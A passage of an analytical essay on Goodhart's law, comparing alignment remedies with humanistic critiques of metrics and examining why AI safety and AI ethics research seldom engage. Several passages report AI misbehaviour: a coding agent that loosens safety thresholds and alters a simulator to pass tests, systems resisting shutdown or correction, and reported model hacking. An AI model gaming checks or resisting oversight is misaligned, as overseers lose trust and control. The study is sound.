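Whether this would satisfy Nguyen depends on how people use the scores. If a magazine combined ten measures of law schools into one rank, students could adopt that rank as easily as the present one. With ten separate lists, they would have to decide which mattered to them. A machine that must choose one action needs some way to combine its proxies, but a person reading a table can keep them separate.

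### Staying near a baseline and stopping early

Developers can also keep the proxy and limit how far they optimise it. When they train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, they commonly subtract a penalty from its reward that grows as its behaviour moves away from the original model's. This assumes the original behaves acceptably and the proxy is fairly reliable for similar behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty affected their gold reward in much the same way as stopping training early, though they warned the result might depend on their settings.

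A critic will ask who chose the baseline, because a penalty for departing from it preserves existing harms while protecting people from new ones. If a hospital keeps its new software close to the old version, for example, patients whom the old version overlooked will gain little.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows when to stop training on a proxy reward. It represents policies as points in a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and rewards as directions. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side of the shape, then along that side.

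Imagine a walker in a walled field who has to get as far as possible in a direction she knows only to within 30 degrees of east. She heads east, which is certain to make progress at first, and follows the wall when she reaches one. If the wall turns her more than 60 degrees away from east, she may be more than 90 degrees off the true direction and losing ground. At 60 degrees, each metre she walks takes her half a metre east, so she should stop once she gains less than that. In general, the threshold is sin θ, where θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy reward (east) and the true reward (the true direction). Here θ is 30°, and sin 30° is one half.

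Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. With the rule it never fell, but the agents lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Much of that caution was unnecessary, since about four in five experiments showed no fall without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

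The developers must also know θ, because if they underestimate it, the rule may give no protection in the worst case. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, which again depends on people who can recognise good results.

Neth's *chill optimisation*, which means stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy, relies entirely on such people. He thinks this is plausible for public policy but admits that noticing a decline can be hard. A department's research may decline for years before anyone sees the damage. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, so a city might abandon a good employment policy because a recession began. Even when people correctly see that a proxy is failing, legal or institutional rules may require them to keep using it. An AI system might resist being switched off, although Neth thinks preventing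 this is easier than constructing an ideal proxy for every situation.

Chill optimisation therefore needs people whose judgement the score has not captured, and Nguyen wants to protect such people. A department could ask outside scholars to read its papers without seeing their citation counts. An engineer would value the scholars' opinions as a check on the proxy, while Nguyen would value the reading itself because it keeps a richer idea of good work in use.

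### Arguments for a general limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers should set a limit on general-purpose AI systems before any trouble appears. They start from the fact that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because models can represent only some behaviours, data are finite, and the search for the best settings ends before it finds them. The objective also does not fully express what its developers want.

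Whether further optimisation helps or harms depends on how the errors from a misspecified goal are distributed. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure that distribution or find out beforehand where the harm begins. Maier and colleagues add the idea of *instrumental convergence*, that systems with very different goals would benefit from staying in operation and gaining resources. A capable system with a wrong goal might therefore resist correction, and people could permanently lose control of it. To prevent this, developers could restrict the model's capacity or stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin.

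The argument is weaker at some steps than others. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have proved the results on error distributions only for specific families, and that loss of control depends on instrumental convergence, which some philosophers dispute. Their description of the harmful case as a "plausible default" is a judgement about real systems, not a theorem.

Their proposal also has a practical problem if nobody can locate the point where harm begins, because developers then can't check that a given limit comes before that point. The risk of an irreversible loss is a good reason to stop early, but developers can't use it to work out how early to stop.

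Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise part of this argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how a system produces them. For example, an objective that rewards any cure for cancer is consequentialist, but one that rewards imitating doctors is not.

In one example, an energy company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so its code still passes. The company could forbid both tricks once it had thought of them, but there would be too many others to list.

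A robot that knows nothing about the world or its designers' wishes will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world in a way that leaves little of value. Marklund and colleagues choose a level of performance between these two and call anything below it catastrophic. They prove that a proxy which avoids catastrophe must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward, where p is the highest chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent has of producing any one particular outcome. D grows as the required performance rises further above what an arbitrary goal would achieve.

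Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the designers want a safe outcome at least half the time, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A rater's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so designers who relied only on such choices would need at least 4 billion of them. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of them. These figures are illustrative.

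The proof assumes that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment and that the agent then optimises it perfectly. It also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of another. This is unrealistic, since someone who objects to one blackout will probably object to the next. A second theorem allows outcomes to fall into known groups that share a value, but knowing one group's value still does not help predict another's. People's values surely generalise further, because a dislike of harming strangers applies to floods as well as blackouts. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work, so it is unclear how much of the danger would remain.

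Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call *Goldilocks' law*. However few bits the designers supply, some proxy combined with some degree of restraint can do better than an uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. Restraint here means a penalty for moving away from those best uninformed policies. The theorem shows that a suitable combination exists but not how to find it. Partly because restraint also sacrifices useful abilities, they suggest research on systems that keep learning about people's preferences while operating.

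A critic of instrumental reason might welcome these limits but would find them insufficient. The limits compensate for missing information, so a company that supplied enough of it would be free to optimise its gambling app as hard as it liked.

### Keeping scores in their place

Nguyen first recommends using metrics in a controlled way, as when a walker regularly asks whether counting steps is making her feel better. For larger groups he recommends *value federalism*, which means holding values at several scales, much as countries set some laws nationally and leave others to states or cities. He thinks people should share a precise target for vaccination, for example, but not for family life.

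Nguyen wants people to confine standardised goals to the organisations that need them. A professor could then argue in committee for 5 per cent more humanities posts and still judge a student's essay by the curiosity it shows.

Value federalism assumes that individuals and small groups understand their own circumstances better than distant officials do. Studies of bureaucracy support this assumption, but they did not test value federalism itself. Local knowledge can also come with local prejudice. If each town defined a good school for itself, parents would find it harder to show that their children's school was failing.

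Reflection also does little to change incentives. A law school that ignored its rank in every private discussion would still lose applicants when its rank fell. Nguyen's remedy is therefore more useful to a student who has come to value the rank than to a dean who never valued it but must still compete for applicants.

An alignment researcher could accept most of this advice, because people who keep their richer values can notice when a proxy fails. But someone training an allocation system on a deadline still needs an objective, and advice to treat it as provisional doesn't help them specify one.

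### A say in the objective and a right to challenge it

People affected by a system can help choose its objective. *WeBuildAI* (Lee et al., 2019) describes a project with a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and decides which organisation receives each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff helped build models of how they would choose, and the models then voted on each donation. The paper reports that this improved the distribution of food and the fairness of the process, and revealed inconsistencies in the charity's earlier decisions.

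This remedy satisfies both sides better than most because it uses preference learning and gives affected people some authority. But it takes time, and the small group who took part might not represent everyone who needs food. A majority could also choose an objective that neglects a minority.

Participation doesn't resolve Nguyen's complaint about scale. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist he discusses, argues that democratic deliberation produces better laws by drawing on what different citizens know. Nguyen doubts that large groups can combine this knowledge without losing much of it, because members have to express themselves in terms that everyone understands. As with his humanities campaign, people can help write a target and still find that it omits much of what they care about.

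The law can let people object to a system after it is in use. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home care some disabled people received. Colin Lecher's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018) describes a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal aid lawyers sued, and the case exposed errors in the software, including one that affected people with her condition. A judge ruled against the state in 2018 because it had not properly notified the public of the change.

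Engineers should welcome such cases because they expose errors. But the ruling was about procedure and did not decide how the state should divide care between people. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Someone who wins may get a corrected decision while the objective behind it stays the same. To make the objective contestable, the law would have to require officials to publish it, give reasons for it and change it if those reasons fail.

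Legal challenges are slow and expensive, and they favour people who can find a lawyer. Publishing a formula also makes it easier to game.

### Refusing to optimise

Tafani wants people to refuse some automated decisions altogether. But a city that scraps its scoring system still has to decide who gets a service, and officials may favour people who resemble them or who know whom to contact.

*Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students in gifted education* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) found evidence of this kind of problem in a large school district. The district had relied on parents and teachers to refer children for gifted programmes. When it screened every child instead, many more poor, Black and Hispanic children qualified, because adults had been overlooking them. Using a standard score protected children from other people's expectations. Similarly,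 doctors' choices in the hospital study corrected little of the software's bias.

Abandoning numbers also makes unequal treatment harder to prove. If each nurse describes each patient in her own words, a family can't easily show that another patient with the same needs receives more care.

Refusal is more persuasive when it rules out a particular trade. The Yavapai did not want a more accurate price for their land, and a city may decide never to shorten a waiting list by removing people who complain. An engineer can treat such a refusal as a constraint that the system may not violate, whatever the reward. Somebody still has to define the constraint, and the definition will have gaps, as contracts do. A critic may add that treating land as sacred involves more than excluding one option from a calculation.

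### Proposals that change the target

Several proposals accept that machines need objectives but reject the usual account of what those objectives should express. Decision theorists can prove that someone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising a utility function, even if nobody has written that function down. Neth argues that building a system with consistent preferences does not ensure that its aims are good, because a perfectly consistent system could still kill everyone.

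Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the ideal of a good assistant. They treat people's preferences as evidence of what that ideal requires.

If a student prefers a finished essay, a system that aims to satisfy her will write it, while one that aims to be a good tutor may ask her a question instead. Aiming to be a good tutor answers part of Horkheimer's charge, because people can argue about whether a tutor ought to write essays without having to treat the student's choice as final.

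The proposal doesn't solve the proxy problem. Developers would still train the system on an approximation of the standard, so a model might learn to sound like a good tutor without helping anyone learn. People may also disagree about what the role requires. A bank may think a good assistant keeps customers, while customers want it to explain how to close an account. Negotiation would help only if the customers had some bargaining power.

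Meaning Labs makes a related objection in a short set of notes on alignment. A machine that watches someone make coffee may miss that she enjoys the process. A machine told to make coffee may produce as much as it can, as fast as it can, when the person asking mainly hopes for camaraderie after publishing a forum post and coffee is a small and probably unnecessary step towards that. Meaning Labs also argues that companies and states will buy AI systems that serve their own interests even if better ones are available, so alignment is partly a market problem. The notes contain no evidence about buyers and don't specify what should replace the market.

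*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise proposes aligning institutions and AI systems together, because an operator's goals may conflict with other people's, as the lender's do. It recommends "thick" models of value, which distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and represent the social setting of people's choices. The proposal addresses both misspecification and conflicts of interest, but a richer model of borrowers' values would not by itself give the lender a reason to use it. Regulators, or borrowers with a real alternative, would have to give the lender that reason.

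### A city with 300 flats

Suppose a city has 300 supported flats for 2,000 homeless applicants, and officials want software to help choose who gets them. They first consider giving the flats to the people who cost the emergency services most, because they already have the cost figures.

An engineer who remembers the hospital algorithm will object that cost is a poor proxy for need, and a critic will add that bills record only the help people managed to get. Both will recommend asking applicants directly about their health and safety, checking the answers against interviews with people who have avoided hospitals, and running a small trial before the city relies on the result.

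They may disagree about how the trial should begin. The engineer might limit how far the new allocation can differ from the old one, so that a mistake does less damage. If caseworkers have been favouring applicants they like, the critic will want a larger change.

Once the questionnaire is in use, caseworkers will learn which answers help an applicant get a flat and may coach their clients. The engineer wants to keep the scoring rules secret and change the questions from time to time, while the critic wants applicants to see the rules so that they can challenge a refusal. The city could publish its objective, show each applicant how it calculated her score and let an independent panel hear appeals. This would make coaching easier, and applicants with persistent caseworkers would benefit most.

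Better questions will not settle what the flats are for. Suppose the city has reliable forecasts for two groups, each with more than 300 people.

| Group | Homeless in a year without a flat | Homeless in a year with a flat | People kept housed by 300 flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 90% | 50% | 120 |
| Less ill | 60% | 10% | 150 |

The city should choose the less ill group if it wants as few homeless people as possible, and the very ill group if it wants to help the people in the worst condition first. The forecasts are equally accurate for both goals. An engineer can show the council what would happen under each objective but needs the council to choose. A critic will want homeless people to have a say in that choice, and will ask why the city has only 300 flats. The engineer may reasonably answer that she doesn't control the housing budget. The critic can reply that a precise score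 may make the shortage look like a fair judgement on the people who don't get a flat.

The engineer and the critic might still agree to use the score less. The city could use it to identify the 1,000 applicants with the greatest need and then draw lots for the flats. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for errors with thick tails, a score needs a correlation with real need of almost 0.99 to justify choosing the top 15 per cent, or 300 people from 2,000. A correlation of 0.9 justifies choosing only about the top half. The engineer may support the lottery because it avoids relying on differences in score that may be mostly error, and the critic may support it because she thinks officials should not rank people by how badly they are suffering. Both would have to accept that someone in desperate need could lose the draw to someone who needs a flat less.

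If researchers later produced a nearly perfect measure of need, the engineer would no longer have a reason to draw lots. Critics who had objected only to the old score's inaccuracy could now accept the ranking, but those who objected to ranking people's suffering would want to keep the lottery.

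## Why the two communities seldom engage each other

In the city with 300 flats, the engineer and the critic improve each other's plans because they have to agree on one scheme. Researchers seldom have to reach such an agreement. Two studies have measured the separation between the communities, although both compare AI safety with AI ethics instead of alignment research with the humanities. AI safety covers alignment and other work on preventing harm from capable systems. AI ethics deals with harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and draws partly on critical theory and STS. AI ethics is only a rough proxy for the humanistic critics, since neither study covers the humanities journals where many of them publish.

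### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve computer-science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also judged relevant. They classed papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5 per cent as mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers, and then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

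Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within either the safety group or the ethics group. They also counted the steps between authors, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. A randomly chosen safety author and ethics author have a 16.9 per cent chance of being connected by five steps or fewer. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels but left the network unchanged, the chance was 21.5 per cent.

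This is good evidence of some separation, but the first figure is hard to interpret. By the study's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because the paper's keywords would count towards both authors' labels. Collaborations between the groups must therefore involve authors who are at least slightly mixed. Mixed authors make up 51 per cent of the network, so the 83.1 per cent figure depends heavily on how the calculation assigns them to a group.

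The two communities are also distant partly because ethics researchers are scattered. Within five steps, 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors are connected, but only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors are, a lower share than for pairs from different groups. Roytburg and Miller warn that contact depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. However, the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled, because a few prolific authors connect the whole network, whatever their subject.

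The choice of keywords matters most for the question of whether the two accounts share a problem. The safety list includes "Goodhart's law", "reward hacking" and "objective misspecification". Suppose a sociologist writes about caseworkers who coach applicants to score well on a housing questionnaire, and calls this reactivity. Her paper may contain the same idea as a paper on reward hacking, but it would match no safety keyword. If she added the words "Goodhart's law", the paper would be classed as mixed. The method can detect shared words and authors, but it misses ideas that the two groups share under different names.

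### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They examined 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly the paper engages with the other field's positions, and again on how far it integrates the two fields' concerns. Dividing each score into low (1 or 2) and high (3 or 4) gives four modes.

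| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share that address reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 10.1% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | Close to the share for disengagement |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 25.4% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 37.5% |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4 per cent of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a low score is not evidence of intent. A paper on protecting image classifiers from noise may omit debates about justice because they fall outside its subject. Without a similar figure for two other neighbouring fields, it is hard to tell whether 95.4 per cent is unusual.

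The classification is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored 272 of the papers and compared their scores with the model's, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found those reasons justified. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons were.

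The last column of the table is the most relevant here. Reward modelling (learning from people what to reward) comes up in 15 of the 59 bridging papers and 12 of the 32 confrontational ones. The bridging papers tend to apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. The confrontational papers are about whether anyone can combine contested values into a single target at all, which is the target test. Work on making models robust against attack appears in a fifth of the disengaged papers and in none of the bridging or confrontational ones.

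The two fields meet most often over values and rewards, and they also clash there. With so few papers, a few different decisions would noticeably change these percentages. But the difference in reward modelling between confrontational and disengaged papers remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mention AI safety, and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mention AI ethics. The safety papers that do mention ethics usually do so only in passing. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright.

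### Careers and standards of evidence

Researchers with separate conferences, funders and departments have few occasions to meet. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) gives some idea of how this works in practice. It draws on a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviews with 17, mainly about *human research*, meaning studies that collect data directly from people.

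One doctoral student said their adviser only wanted better benchmark results, so the student planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research while slipping in the questions they cared about. A theoretical researcher avoided studies of people because she feared that colleagues would see her as doing "'woman' research". Cost also matters, as one interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to give up a $300,000 study after losing a grant. Speaking of a conference meant to unite the fields, a governance researcher said the safety groups have "money and presence". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists money among the causes of the divide, along with political differences and different workplace cultures, and calls it simplistic to blame money alone.

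The two communities also have different standards of evidence. Technical researchers in the survey collaborated across disciplines less often than those who study society or governance. Some knew little about qualitative methods, and one thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate. Another interviewee, who does sociotechnical work, said that a careful researcher can learn a lot from ten people, but an obsession with scale makes this hard to explain.

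The difference is smaller than these remarks suggest. Using a statistical model, Bo and colleagues estimate that, for serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people about 0.74 points more useful than other methods, and technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points more useful. One technical researcher complained of an "obsession with a single metric" and of arbitrary scales from 0 to 100 that everyone then aligns around, a complaint similar to Strathern's about universities.

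Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that tries to bring the fields together, so their respondents were probably more open to collaboration than most. Only ten respondents did philosophical or other normative work, too few to include in the comparisons. The gap is likely to be wider for someone like Horkheimer, who offers neither interviews nor experiments.

Different vocabulary adds to the difficulty, since a search for "reward misspecification" won't find Power's book on audit. People can fix this fairly easily by learning a few words or asking a colleague. But using the same phrase does not guarantee that people understand the idea behind it. Strathern's sentence about targets, for example, reached alignment researchers without much of her argument about universities.

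### Distraction, vagueness and distrust

Some researchers have principled reasons for not engaging with the other community. Roytburg and Miller describe a *distraction argument* against AI safety, in which AI ethics researchers claim that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harms that people already suffer, especially those in marginalised groups.

The argument assumes that the two fields compete for a fixed supply of money and attention. A particular grant is fixed, but public attention may not be, because alarm about one danger can make people more curious about another. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) argues that the perceived conflict comes mostly from misunderstandings, and suggests that the two fields join forces against accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster.

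Events have also weakened the claim that loss of control is purely speculative. Naked Punch's *AI and Constitutive Power*, an essay by a humanities scholar, lists reports from July and August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Meta had hacked into other companies. These incidents are present harms, though they don't establish that AI threatens humanity's survival. The distraction argument applies even less to reward misspecification, because flattering chatbots and hostile feeds already affect people. An ethics researcher can care about them without believing in any future catastrophe.

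Engineers make a different complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the *scoping argument*. They say that a demand for justice or inclusion may be right, but that it doesn't specify what to change in a model. This objection is fair to Horkheimer and Adorno, who refuse on principle to describe the right state of the world, but not to Obermeyer and colleagues, who also showed how to reduce the bias they found. Some critics' recommendations, such as "Do not build this system", are specific but outside an engineer's power to carry out.

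The two groups also distrust each other's motives. In 2022, Vox's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* reported that many alignment researchers saw ethics work at the leading laboratories as glorified public relations, while ethics researchers thought alignment researchers were obsessed with problems that might never arise. Yet many ethics researchers also complained that their employers didn't take their work seriously, and many alignment researchers accused others in their own field of helping to build more dangerous systems. Like Zajko, members of both groups therefore suspect that companies use talk of responsibility as cover.

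Vox suggests that the hostility came from a scarcity of attention, because people who fear that nobody is listening will resent anyone who is heard. By contrast, it notes, scientists who study today's heat waves don't usually condemn those who study the climate in 2100. The article calls this explanation an instinct, and later evidence counts against it as the main cause. Public attention to AI has grown enormously since 2022, but both bibliometric studies still found the fields largely separate in papers up to 2025.

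Careers and standards of evidence probably explain more of the lack of engagement than hostility does. People who think another field is dangerous or dishonest tend to say so, as in the 32 confrontational papers. The 3,373 disengaged papers are easier to explain if most researchers had no professional reason to read the other field's work.

### What a few reference lists contain

Citations can reveal contact that co-authorship misses, since a philosopher can learn from a paper without meeting the people who wrote it. A manual check of two reference lists, neither from a central work, is much too small to establish a pattern, but it gives an idea of what each side overlooks.

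Roytburg and Miller cite an article about Michel Foucault and technology for the influence of critical theory on AI ethics, and an article about posthumanism for the influence of STS. Their 58 references include several well-known books on race, gender and data, but nothing by Horkheimer, Adorno, Campbell, Strathern, Porter, Espeland or Nguyen. A reader following these references would learn about bias and surveillance but could miss the long literature on what happens when people try to maximise a measure.

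The essay in Naked Punch accuses the humanities of being "asleep at the wheel" while engineers decide the future of AI. About a third of the 27 entries in its bibliography are on alignment, including Anthropic's constitution for training its Claude models, but none is about reward misspecification or Goodhart's law. The essay instead uses the philosopher Walter Benjamin to argue that a constitution can't justify the act of imposing it, so a sufficiently capable model might revolt against its own. That is a real problem about power, and it leads the essay to agree with some of the most pessimistic alignment writers.

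However, the literature missing from the essay affects its argument. The essay says that public proposals for solving the alignment problem are "very few and far between", but researchers have proposed remedies for reward hacking.

Several works discussed earlier do engage with the other community. Manheim and Garrabrant connect their categories with Campbell's law, and Neth answers Nguyen directly. Among the critics, Zajko examines in detail how companies collect human feedback, as do Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues. Feedback is a natural subject for both communities because it involves paid workers and written instructions that a sociologist can study, and a reward that an engineer can optimise.

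### Two public exchanges

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of frontier systems for at least six months because of possible catastrophic effects. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, a group of researchers who also worked on the social risks of AI criticised the letter because they thought it focused too much on speculative risks and neglected harm that the industry was already causing.

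Despite the dispute, the two sides agreed on some remedies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who wrote one of the best-known replies, supported the letter's call for ways to distinguish synthetic from real media. Roytburg and Miller cite support for the pause as evidence that the two communities have something in common, whereas Bristow and colleagues say the exchange brought the communities' conflict to wider attention. Both can be right, because people may agree that companies should slow down but disagree about what should happen next. Someone who fears losing control of a machine could accept ending the pause once researchers know how to control it, while someone who objects to the companies' power would want to change who makes the decisions.

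The second exchange was a 2026 panel at Harvard, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (2026), with Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback programme at Anthropic, and Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft. Moira Weigel, a scholar of comparative literature, chaired it. Kernion said that the human mind doesn't differ in kind from a monkey's, and that he had always liked the idea of the mind as a computer. But he thought language models differed greatly from people in one respect, because they start afresh in every conversation while a person's experience accumulates.

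Archer relies on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who wrote that people find themselves "thrown" into a world that already exists. Archer thinks this is why people can adapt when the world frustrates them. A machine can excel at chess, which has fixed rules, but he doubts that it can step back when somebody gives it an impossible task.

His doubt is close to Horkheimer's complaint about reasoning that never questions its ends. A developer could test it by giving a model a programming task with tests that no honest solution can pass, then seeing whether the model reports the problem or cheats. The result would reflect more than intelligence, because people also cheat when they face impossible targets. Archer would need to say what behaviour would count as stepping back, and Kernion would need to decide whether his human raters reward it.

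There is little sign that either exchange changed anyone's mind, perhaps partly because of the format. The letter and the replies to it addressed the public, and the panel had a very broad subject. John and colleagues learned more from the commentaries on their theory of proxy failure, which raised specific objections to a specific claim, and they narrowed the claim in response.

### The case for staying apart

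Closer contact has drawbacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour it, but they accept that separate communities can pursue different lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis could dilute. Ignoring the other field also helps researchers concentrate, since someone trying to stop a model from failing on blurred images may gain nothing from a debate about instrumental reason.

Critics of metrics have a further reason to be wary. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared benchmarks that measure alignment as a single property. Such a benchmark might require a model both to resist attempts to trick it into breaking its rules and to treat different groups fairly. Many developers would find this useful, but a critic who objects to putting unlike goods on a common scale would have to help build such a scale to be heard.

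Roytburg and Miller also want conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. Their study uses co-authorship as a proxy for engagement, so Goodhart's law applies to this remedy. If a conference demands a social scientist on every paper, some teams will just add a name, and the co-authorship network will look better connected whether or not anyone has learned anything. Bo and colleagues warn of a similar danger, *human-washing*, in which researchers include a few human participants to make a study look valid without asking anything that might change its conclusions.

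Distance can also protect scholars' independence. A scholar who relies on a company for data or grants may hesitate to say that the company should abandon a product. Tafani's call to refuse some automated decisions would be hard to make from inside a team whose job is to improve them.

The separation does the most damage when one field's remedy harms something the other wants to protect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. An engineer who measures only toxicity will miss this, and a critic who doesn't know how the method works will struggle to suggest a correction. Separation also leads people to rediscover old ideas. Campbell described the corruption of indicators in 1974, and alignment researchers could have used his cases decades later. Critics could use El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results to identify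 which measures are likely to fail when optimised and which are safe to use.

Such problems require people to work together on a particular question, but not to merge their fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defend only this narrower kind of contact and concede that confrontation or distance may sometimes work better. A city allocating flats could use both approaches. One critic could help the engineer write the questionnaire, and another, who had no part in writing it, could sit on the panel that hears appeals.
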